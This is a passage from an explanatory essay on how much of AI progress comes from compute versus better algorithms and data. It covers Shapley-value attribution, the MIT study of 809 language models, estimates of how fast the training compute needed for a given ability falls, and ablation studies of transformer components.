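Effective compute doesn't solve this problem, because choosing a reference method amounts to choosing an order. The old method would need $10^9$ units of compute to match the final capability of 9, so effective compute measured by the old method rose a million-fold, from $10^3$ to $10^9$. Physical compute accounts for half of that rise on a log scale. The new method could have reached the starting capability of 3 with only $10^2$ units, so effective compute measured by the new method rose 10,000-fold, from $10^2$ to $10^6$. Physical compute accounts for 75% of that rise on the same scale.

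A common solution is to average each cause's share over the possible orders. The result is called the Shapley value, after a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In the toy case, compute's share is the average of 50% and 75%, or 62.5%. With three causes, there are six orders to average.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used this rule to explain improvements in image recognition. Between AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, and the later ResNet50, they attributed 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to compute. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, they attributed 25% to algorithms, 50% to compute and 25% to data. The shares depend heavily on which two models a researcher compares.

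Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did the same for language models. From a recurrent network of 2012 to GPT-3, they attributed 49% of the improvement to more parameters and 32% to more training text. Together these put compute's share at 81%, compared with 58% in the same paper's calculation with logarithms. The two figures cover different periods and use different scales of success, but a reader would get quite a different impression of compute's importance from one than from the other.

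The Shapley value is a reasonable way to split credit, but it doesn't predict the result of any experiment. In the toy case, it credits compute with 62.5% of the gain, while adding compute to the old method gives 50% of the gain and taking it away from the new method loses 75%.

### Swapping old and new

In some fields researchers can actually make the swap. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did it for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. They ran three old and three modern programs on computers from 1999 and 2019, with 200 problems and 15 minutes for each. These are the results of the best program in each group:

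| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996 to 2003 | 73 solved | 93 solved |
| Programs from 2016 to 2019 | 106 solved | 195 solved |

Fichte and colleagues compared the 93 problems that old programs solved on new hardware with the 106 that new programs solved on old hardware, and concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. But the full table leaves more room for disagreement, because hardware's share depends on the order of the changes. Hardware accounts for 20 of the 122 problems gained (16%) if it changes first and 89 (73%) if it changes last, an average of 45%. More than half of the gain, 69 problems, needed both the new hardware and the new programs.

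One reason is that programmers write for the computers they have. MapleSat was the best of the six programs on the 2019 computer but the worst of the three modern ones on the 1999 computer. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) treats this adaptation as a third factor, alongside better software and bigger computers. He proposes measuring it in chess by finding how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one on old hardware, and how much the old one needs to beat the new one on new hardware.

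*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared two versions of the chess program Stockfish. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while good home computers had become about 8 times faster. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, so hardware's share on a logarithmic scale is 37.5%. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimated that a modern version of Stockfish on a 1997 computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. Home computers running the software of the time reached that level only around 2006.

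Nobody has done a full swap for language models, but a rough estimate is possible for today's compute with the methods of 2012. Grok 4 used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain from better methods between 2014 and 2023. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves the equivalent of about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP with 2023 methods, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 used. The real result would probably be worse, because language models in 2012 were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and so can't make good use of thousands of chips working in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage over such networks grows with scale.

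With only the compute of 2012, modern methods would produce a language model that is useless for most of what people now do with AI. Training AlexNet that year took about $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a language model with about 63 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of text. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 3.7 for this model, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. The smaller model would typically give the right next token a probability of about 2%, while Chinchilla gives it 14%.

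The losses from going back to the old compute and from going back to the old method can add up to more than 100% of the gain. In the toy case, they are 75% and 50%. It can be true both that most of the progress would not have happened without compute and that most of it would not have happened without new methods.

These swaps also leave out how researchers would have adapted. If compute had stopped growing in 2012, they would have looked for methods that suit small computers, and they might have found quite a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern training techniques to a 1989 network that reads handwritten digits and cut its error rate by more than half, with no extra compute or data. But when he tried a miniature transformer with the same compute, it did badly. Epoch AI likewise suspects that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would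 have been a waste. Some of the best current methods might never have looked promising without large amounts of compute.

### The MIT study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading companies owe their position to private techniques or to scale. As a measure of capability they used scores on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. They calculated each model's compute with the $6ND$ rule and fitted the equation

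$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score as a fraction and $c$ is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The period term $\delta$ has a separate value for each of three periods of roughly equal length, and captures progress that all developers shared. The developer term $\nu$ captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the part of an individual model's result that the other terms don't explain.

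Mertens and colleagues then used Shapley values to divide up the variation in scores. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) explains how this works for a regression. The researcher adds the variables one at a time, records how much each improves the fit, and averages that improvement over every possible order.

Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation, the developer about 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from major developers, compute's share was 45%. These figures describe differences between models, but they also include some growth over time because the sample covers two and a half years.

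The unexplained share is large partly because of the sample. Of the 809 models, 770 are versions of 211 base models. Versions of the same base have nearly the same training compute in the data, so compute can't explain why one scores higher than another.

### What better methods were worth

The regression can convert any of its terms into a compute-equivalent gain. Tenfold compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, and a release date in the last period rather than the first adds 0.692. So the shared progress was worth

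$$10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

times the compute. All of it came between the first period and the second, and the third was no better. If the whole field was steadily improving its methods, this is an odd result. It suggests that the period term also reflects changes in which models got onto the leaderboard.

Differences between developers were larger. By the same conversion, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently as small developers. Efficiency also varied widely within individual companies. After allowing for the developer and the release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

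Some of these gains may have the same problem as DistilBERT. Microsoft's models in this period included the Phi series, which was trained partly on text generated by larger models. The $6ND$ rule counts the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used for the larger ones.

The problem is clearer in the study's result for modest abilities. Among major developers, the smallest amount of compute that reached a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from $10^{23.1}$ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to $10^{21.4}$ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was about 8,000-fold. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on the larger model's outputs. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, more than Flan-UL2 took. The 50-fold fall is real for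 a company that already has a suitable large model, but it doesn't measure the compute needed to reach that score from scratch.

### Compute's share at the frontier

The study's best-known finding, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, is based on two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the top score in the first period, 30.2%, with $10^{23.9}$ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the top score in the last period, 84.6%, with an estimated $10^{27.6}$ FLOP.

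GPT-4.5 used $10^{3.7}$, or about 5,000, times as much compute as Llama 2. At 0.789 per tenfold increase, this should add $3.7 \times 0.789 \approx 2.9$ to the log-odds. The score rose from −0.84 to 1.70 in log-odds, a gain of 2.5, so compute explains about 115% of the improvement. Shared progress added another 0.7 and the change of company 0.3, while the terms for the individual models subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute and Llama 2 did better than it predicts for one from Meta.

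The 80 to 90% figure comes from a different calculation, which divides up each model's score rather than the improvement. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on what the researchers count as zero. For example, the researchers measure shared progress from the first period, so they attribute none of Llama 2's score to such progress, however much Meta had learned from earlier research. Shares of the improvement are easier to interpret, but fragile.

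The study starts from Llama 2, which was not really at the frontier, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. This makes the growth in frontier compute look much larger than it was. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, frontier compute would have grown about 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, not 5,000-fold.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. It is $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, eight times the figure for Grok 4, which was still Epoch AI's largest known estimate more than a year later.

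Because these estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The top model in the last period was then DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%. They attribute 1.5 of its gain in log-odds over Llama 2 to compute. They list the total gain as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but the gain calculated from the two models' scores is 1.8. With the corrected total, compute's share is 81%, which seems to confirm the main result.

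But the compute figure for DeepSeek V3 appears to be wrong. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure of $10^{25.8}$ FLOP is what the $6ND$ rule gives for all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is only about four times Llama 2's compute and lowers compute's share of the improvement to about a quarter.

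The 0.789 is uncertain too. It comes mostly from small open models, but the frontier calculation applies it to the largest ones. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.467. Shared progress added 0.799, which converts to a compute-equivalent gain of about 50 instead of 7.5.

| Comparison | Increase in compute | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Compute's share of the improvement |
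|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, as in the study | 5,000-fold | 0.789 | 115% |
| The same, with the slope for larger models | 5,000-fold | 0.467 | 68% |
| Llama 2 to DeepSeek V3, with the study's compute figure | 80-fold | 0.789 | 81% |
| The same, counting only active parameters | 4-fold | 0.789 | 25% |

The last row is still a rough estimate, because correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope. Even so, the study doesn't support a figure as precise as 80 to 90%. Its finding that compute predicts about a third of the differences across all the models is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on two data points.

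Newer models also tend to use more compute, especially at the frontier, and no method of dividing credit can fully separate causes that move together. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) shows that if several variables are perfectly correlated and only one affects the outcome, the Shapley value still gives them all equal credit. The correlation between compute and release date is far from perfect, because developers kept releasing small models. But these small models can show how much large ones gain from better methods only if the gain is the same at every scale.

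Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the effect of compute differ between periods. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.64 to the log-odds in the first period and 0.80 in the last. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an increase of more than 80%. The test therefore can't rule out that newer methods make better use of large amounts of compute.

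The results were similar on a second benchmark, a set of hard competition mathematics problems. Shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 11, and compute accounted for 75% of the top scores at the start and 73% at the end. Efficiency varied far more between models from the same developer, by a factor of 186, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. Both benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, so they provide little evidence about performance on long tasks such as building software.

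The study also covers only training compute. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When they included them, frontier progress depended less on training compute, which was still the largest factor.

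## How fast the compute needed for a given ability has fallen

Developers can now match older models with far less training compute than those models used. Researchers call this reduction software progress when it comes from better methods or data. Many papers call it algorithmic progress, though few of them can separate the effect of methods from that of data. Papers give its speed as a factor per year or as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the compute needed to fall by half. A halving time of $T$ months means the compute needed falls by a factor of $2^{12/T}$ a year, so 8 months is about 2.8-fold a year and 3 months is 16-fold.

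### Following the cheapest model

The simplest way to measure software progress is to pick a score and track over time the least training compute that any model has used to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, or falling by a factor of 1.7 a year.

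Progress was already uneven across tasks. For English-to-French translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system, a nearly fourfold reduction per year.

This method doesn't require a theory of how compute affects ability, but it works only if someone has trained a model that reaches the chosen score using little compute. The result also depends on which score is chosen. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried the method on language models as a check on their main result, the compute needed to match Nvidia's Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher.

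### Adding time to the scaling law

The other method uses every model with known inputs, including those that set no record. Researchers fit a scaling law with an extra term for the release date, which captures how much better newer models perform with the same resources. Erdil and Besiroglu applied it to image recognition in 2022 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 months. According to Tadepalli, their 95% interval was 4 to 25 months.

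Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended the method to language. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ with "effective" versions that grow over time:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha' t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta' t}$$

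Here $t$ is the number of years from a reference date to the model's publication. If $D_{\text{eff}}$ is twice $D$, a model gets as much from its text as a model from the reference date would have got from twice as much. Putting these into the Chinchilla formula gives

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}} t} + B D^{-\beta} e^{-\beta_{\text{year}} t}$$

where $\alpha' = \alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha$ and $\beta' = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. The two yearly coefficients describe how the loss falls with the date when size and text stay the same.

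Effective data doubles when $e^{\beta' T_D} = 2$, and effective parameters double in the same way, so the doubling times are

$$T_D = \frac{\beta}{\beta_{\text{year}}} \ln 2, \qquad T_N = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha_{\text{year}}} \ln 2$$

Training compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two growth rates add:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

$T_C$ is the time it takes for effective compute to double, or equivalently for the compute needed for a given loss to halve. The preprint's central values were $\alpha = 0.068$, $\alpha_{\text{year}} = 0.004$, $\beta = 0.040$ and $\beta_{\text{year}} = 0.036$. These give growth rates of 0.06 a year for parameters and 0.90 for data, which sum to 0.96. Dividing $\ln 2$ by 0.96 gives 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and reported a median of 8.4 months,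 with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. At the median, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, and the interval corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 6.3.

The fit shows that newer models need less compute, but not whether this is because they make better use of parameters or of text. Neither the yearly coefficient for parameters nor the one for text is statistically significant, because in resamples where one is high the other tends to be low.

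It also attributes to software every improvement that model size and the amount of training text don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that capital and labour don't explain. Such a remainder can have many sources. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues roughly estimate that models' growing ability to read longer passages at once could have reduced the loss each year by an amount equal to 10% to 60% of the reduction from all algorithmic progress.

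The uncertainty grew in the version of the paper presented at a conference later in 2024. Its preferred formula gave a halving time of 6.1 months instead of 8.4. Across many versions of the formula, the halving time was about 8 months, with an interval of 2 to 22 months. The widely quoted figure of threefold a year comes from this 8-month result, and the interval corresponds to 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

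### Estimates from newer models

Those models were all from before 2024, and the fit covered only pre-training. In their 2025 paper on stitching benchmarks together, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the rate for more recent models, using their capability scale instead of loss. They assumed that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $C_m$ is a model's capability, $F_m$ its training compute and $b$ the quality of its software. To find $k$, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

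$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

a year. The trouble is that $k$ comes from only 12 models and sits in the denominator of an exponent. With the slope from Llama 2 alone, the answer is 4-fold a year, and with the slope from Llama 3.1 it is 20-fold. Including statistical error, the range was 1-fold to 50-fold.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given METR time horizon fell by a factor of 3 each year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows both. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. If they are right, forecasters can't assume that software progress will continue at its past rate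 when compute grows more slowly.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) returned to tracking the model that needed the least training compute, this time for releases from 2023 to 2025. It measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most fell about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

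Scher distinguishes this "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing ability falls, from frontier progress, which is how much more capable the best models become without extra compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers can train on the leader's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable. So a 20-fold yearly rate of catch-up doesn't mean that better software alone would give a leading developer the benefit of 20 times the compute each year.

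In February 2026 Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence in an Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year, counting gains from both pre-training and post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho added that the guess might be different on another day.

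| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year | Halving time | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 1.7-fold | 16 months | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, preprint | Loss on text | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| The same, conference version | Loss on text | 3-fold | 8 months | 1.5 to 64 |
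| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2 to 40 |
| Scher, overall view | Catch-up on an index | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026 review | Overall judgement | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2 to 50 |

With physical compute growing fivefold a year, Ho's interval implies that compute accounts for anywhere from 29% to 70% of the growth in effective compute.

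Later publications have mostly reused these estimates, so their figures depend on which studies they cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), an AI governance paper, gives 3-fold to 60-fold.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Ho also checks the rate with a single pair of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU. Ho estimated how much more compute a model of GPT-3's kind would have needed to match that score, based on how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's GPT models that don't reason at length. The estimate implies that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell 2-fold to 5-fold a year between the two releases.

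Over about 5.2 years, those rates compound to gains of 37-fold and 4,300-fold. GPT-3 used $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so matching gpt-oss-20b without software progress would have taken between $10^{25}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP. The upper figure is more than twice Grok 4's training compute.

The true rate of software progress may be higher, because the later GPT models also had better software and the comparison attributes some of the resulting improvement to compute. But it may also be lower, because gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before it answers, so some of its advantage over GPT-3 comes from extra inference compute. gpt-oss-20b may also have learned from a larger model whose training compute the comparison leaves out.

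### Few models and uncertain compute

A trend line fitted to only two or three models can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a fivefold fall in a month works out at $5^{12}$, or 244 million-fold, a year. Nobody improved training methods fivefold in that month. xAI had probably used more compute than it needed.

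Other pairs of models suggest slow progress. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares Chinchilla, from March 2022, with Alibaba's Qwen-14B, from September 2023. Qwen-14B scored 66.3% on MMLU, slightly below Chinchilla's 67.6%, and used $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, compared with Chinchilla's $5.8 \times 10^{23}$. The compute needed for roughly this score therefore fell only about 1.7-fold a year.

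On Scher's steepest line, the compute needed falls about 30,000-fold a year. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after that model came out, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, objected that Scher's results depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah conceded the point, but still thought the wide spread showed that the method was unreliable.

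Scher and Shah disagreed more about the method than about the rate. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach one level of the index, and Shah predicted about 13-fold. I find Shah's preference for the median sensible, because a few extreme lines can't move it far.

Errors in the compute figures also distort these estimates more than they distort most statistics, because picking the model that used the least compute at each level of ability tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis found that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, largely because of wrong figures for a couple of models in Epoch AI's database.

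Even when the compute figures are right, the estimated rate depends on the capability level chosen. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tracked the model that needed the least compute within each of several narrow bands of capability. The compute needed fell 400-fold a year in a band around Claude 2, threefold in the band just below it, and twofold in one that includes GPT-4.5 and o1. The median was about 10-fold a year. There is no obvious reason why neighbouring bands should differ by a factor of more than 100, so most of the variation is probably noise.

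Developers may also tune newer models to popular benchmarks, which would make software progress look faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had published scores with those on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a difference equal to about a fifth of a year of frontier progress and not statistically significant. Such tuning is unlikely to explain software progress of several-fold a year, although the test can't detect tuning that raises scores on every benchmark without helping in real work.

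### Differences between developers

The formula with a time term assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, because developers decide how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

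If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, the fit attributes some of the gains from their methods to the text and underestimates software progress. If developers with better methods use less text because they don't need more, the fit overestimates software progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between text and software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

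To roughly estimate the real bias, Whitfill compared values of the exponent $\beta$. Experiments with a fixed method gave about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.04 from historical models. The rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, so using the experimental exponent would divide it by about nine. The rate for data would fall from 0.90 to 0.10, and effective data would grow by about 10% a year instead of more than doubling.

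Ho calls this objection potentially devastating, but the factor of nine is probably too large. The historical fit left out the floor $E$, and leaving it out usually makes the exponent much smaller, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got similar exponents with and without the floor, but they also say their data give a poor estimate of it.

Mertens and colleagues avoid the assumption by giving each major developer its own term, and they still find fast progress. All developers shared a 7.5-fold gain between the midpoints of the study's first and last periods. Those midpoints are about 20 months apart, so the gain comes to about 3.5-fold a year.

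### Similar numbers for different things

Ho is somewhat reassured that different approaches all show rapid progress. But the approaches are not independent, since Scher's analysis and the one by Ho, Denain and colleagues both use Epoch AI's compute estimates. Similar numbers can also measure different things.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes this case about three estimated halving times of 6 to 8 months, including the 2024 estimate of 8 months. Byrnes thinks much of the 2024 estimate reflects the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales, which the formula wrongly represents as a steady supply of new methods.

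Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses that software improves about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their peak speed it can use drops from 60% to 40%, then its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may count this as a 1.5-fold software improvement, but an outsider has already counted the extra operations as growth in compute. Byrnes admits having no experience training language models, and Amodei may know of improvements that are not public.

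The last figure, from a separate study by Gundlach and colleagues, measures the cost of running models rather than training them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they found that the price of achieving a given score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond fell 3.2-fold a year among open models. Tadepalli takes the figure's closeness to the training estimates as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree, but this is weak evidence because developers can trade one cost for the other. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can make a model about 10 times cheaper to run. Conversely, Scher notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was seven months older, with about a tenth of the training compute, but cost more to use because its answers were much longer.

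Byrnes also looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. Only the methods and the data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they cut it 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, which is much slower than most estimates for larger models.

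Software progress also seems to vary by subject. Zhang and colleagues found that, at a given amount of compute, the best scores kept rising in mathematics but stayed close to the earlier limit on MMLU-Pro. A single yearly rate of progress may therefore be too high for tests of knowledge and too low for mathematics, where developers have concentrated much of their post-training.

Another reason Ho is uneasy about the estimate of 10-fold a year is that it implies DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gap. Ho suspects that much of it comes from better data and from a few inventions whose benefits grow with the amount of compute.

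## How much model design contributes, and why it depends on scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are similar even when compared part by part. DeepSeek-V3 differs in that it is a mixture of experts, keeps less in memory as it reads, marks the order of the tokens differently and rescales its internal numbers by a simpler rule. Each change helps a little, but the improvements up to 2023 would have to multiply to a factor of 22,000 to match the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

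### Removing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains in a study first posted in November 2025 and since revised. They ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one part at a time with an older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range. Position encoding gives the model each token's position in the passage. The activation function is a simple non-linear step between the multiplications.

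| Part | Older version | Newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of normalization | after each layer | before each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | fixed sine waves | rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Normalization rule | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | inverse square root | cosine | under 1.05 |

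Each of these changes improves efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with the older normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

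Gundlach and colleagues found the same shortfall when they went further back, to the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual kind of recurrent network in language models before 2017. An LSTM carries forward a running summary of what it has read. Multiplying all the individual gains since then predicts a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

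The size of the shortfall depends partly on how it is measured. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to many runs, whereas individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. By the second method, the newer parts combine better but still contribute very little. Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers, the total at this scale is about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

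### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

The gap widens because the two designs have different scaling exponents. If a transformer trained with compute $C_T$ has the same reducible loss as an LSTM trained with $C_L$, the fitted lines give

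$$86.2\,C_T^{-0.093} = 39.7\,C_L^{-0.067}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C_T^{0.39}$$

With every tenfold increase in compute, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale. The exponents are nearly equal for the modern and Retro transformers, at 0.093 and 0.089, and for transformers trained with the optimizer SGD and those trained with AdamW.

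An LSTM compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can access any earlier token directly. This may be why extra compute helps transformers more.

At the compute budgets of 2017, the fitted lines put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had arrived at 60-fold from historical models. Gundlach and colleagues also extended the lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

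| Change | Gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts (about 2) and newer parts (about 1.3) | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

On this account, 88% of the gain comes from two changes whose value grows with compute. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain to be explained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

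Some accounts quote a total of more than 20,000 because they rely on an earlier version of the study, which extended the lines to about $10^{23}$ FLOP. The latest version uses a lower budget, about 1/24 of the compute GPT-3 used in 2020, and this choice affects the result a good deal. The same lines would give a larger gain for the biggest runs of 2023.

### The gain from splitting compute better

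Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from dividing compute between model size and text as the Chinchilla study advised, instead of as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. For each budget, they used the Chinchilla formula to predict the loss with Kaplan's recommended split, then found the least compute that could reach that loss with the best split. The ratio of the budget to this minimum is close to 1 at $10^{19}$ FLOP, within the range of Kaplan's own experiments. It rises to 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and would be about 18 at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

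The figure of 3.7 is probably too high. The calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants, and with the corrected ones the gain is about 2.4. It also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's formula exactly, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-3. For GPT-3's budget, the formula gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained a model about a third that size on three times as much text. With the corrected constants, the best split between model size and data would have saved OpenAI only about 40% of the compute.

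### Progress depends on the reference model

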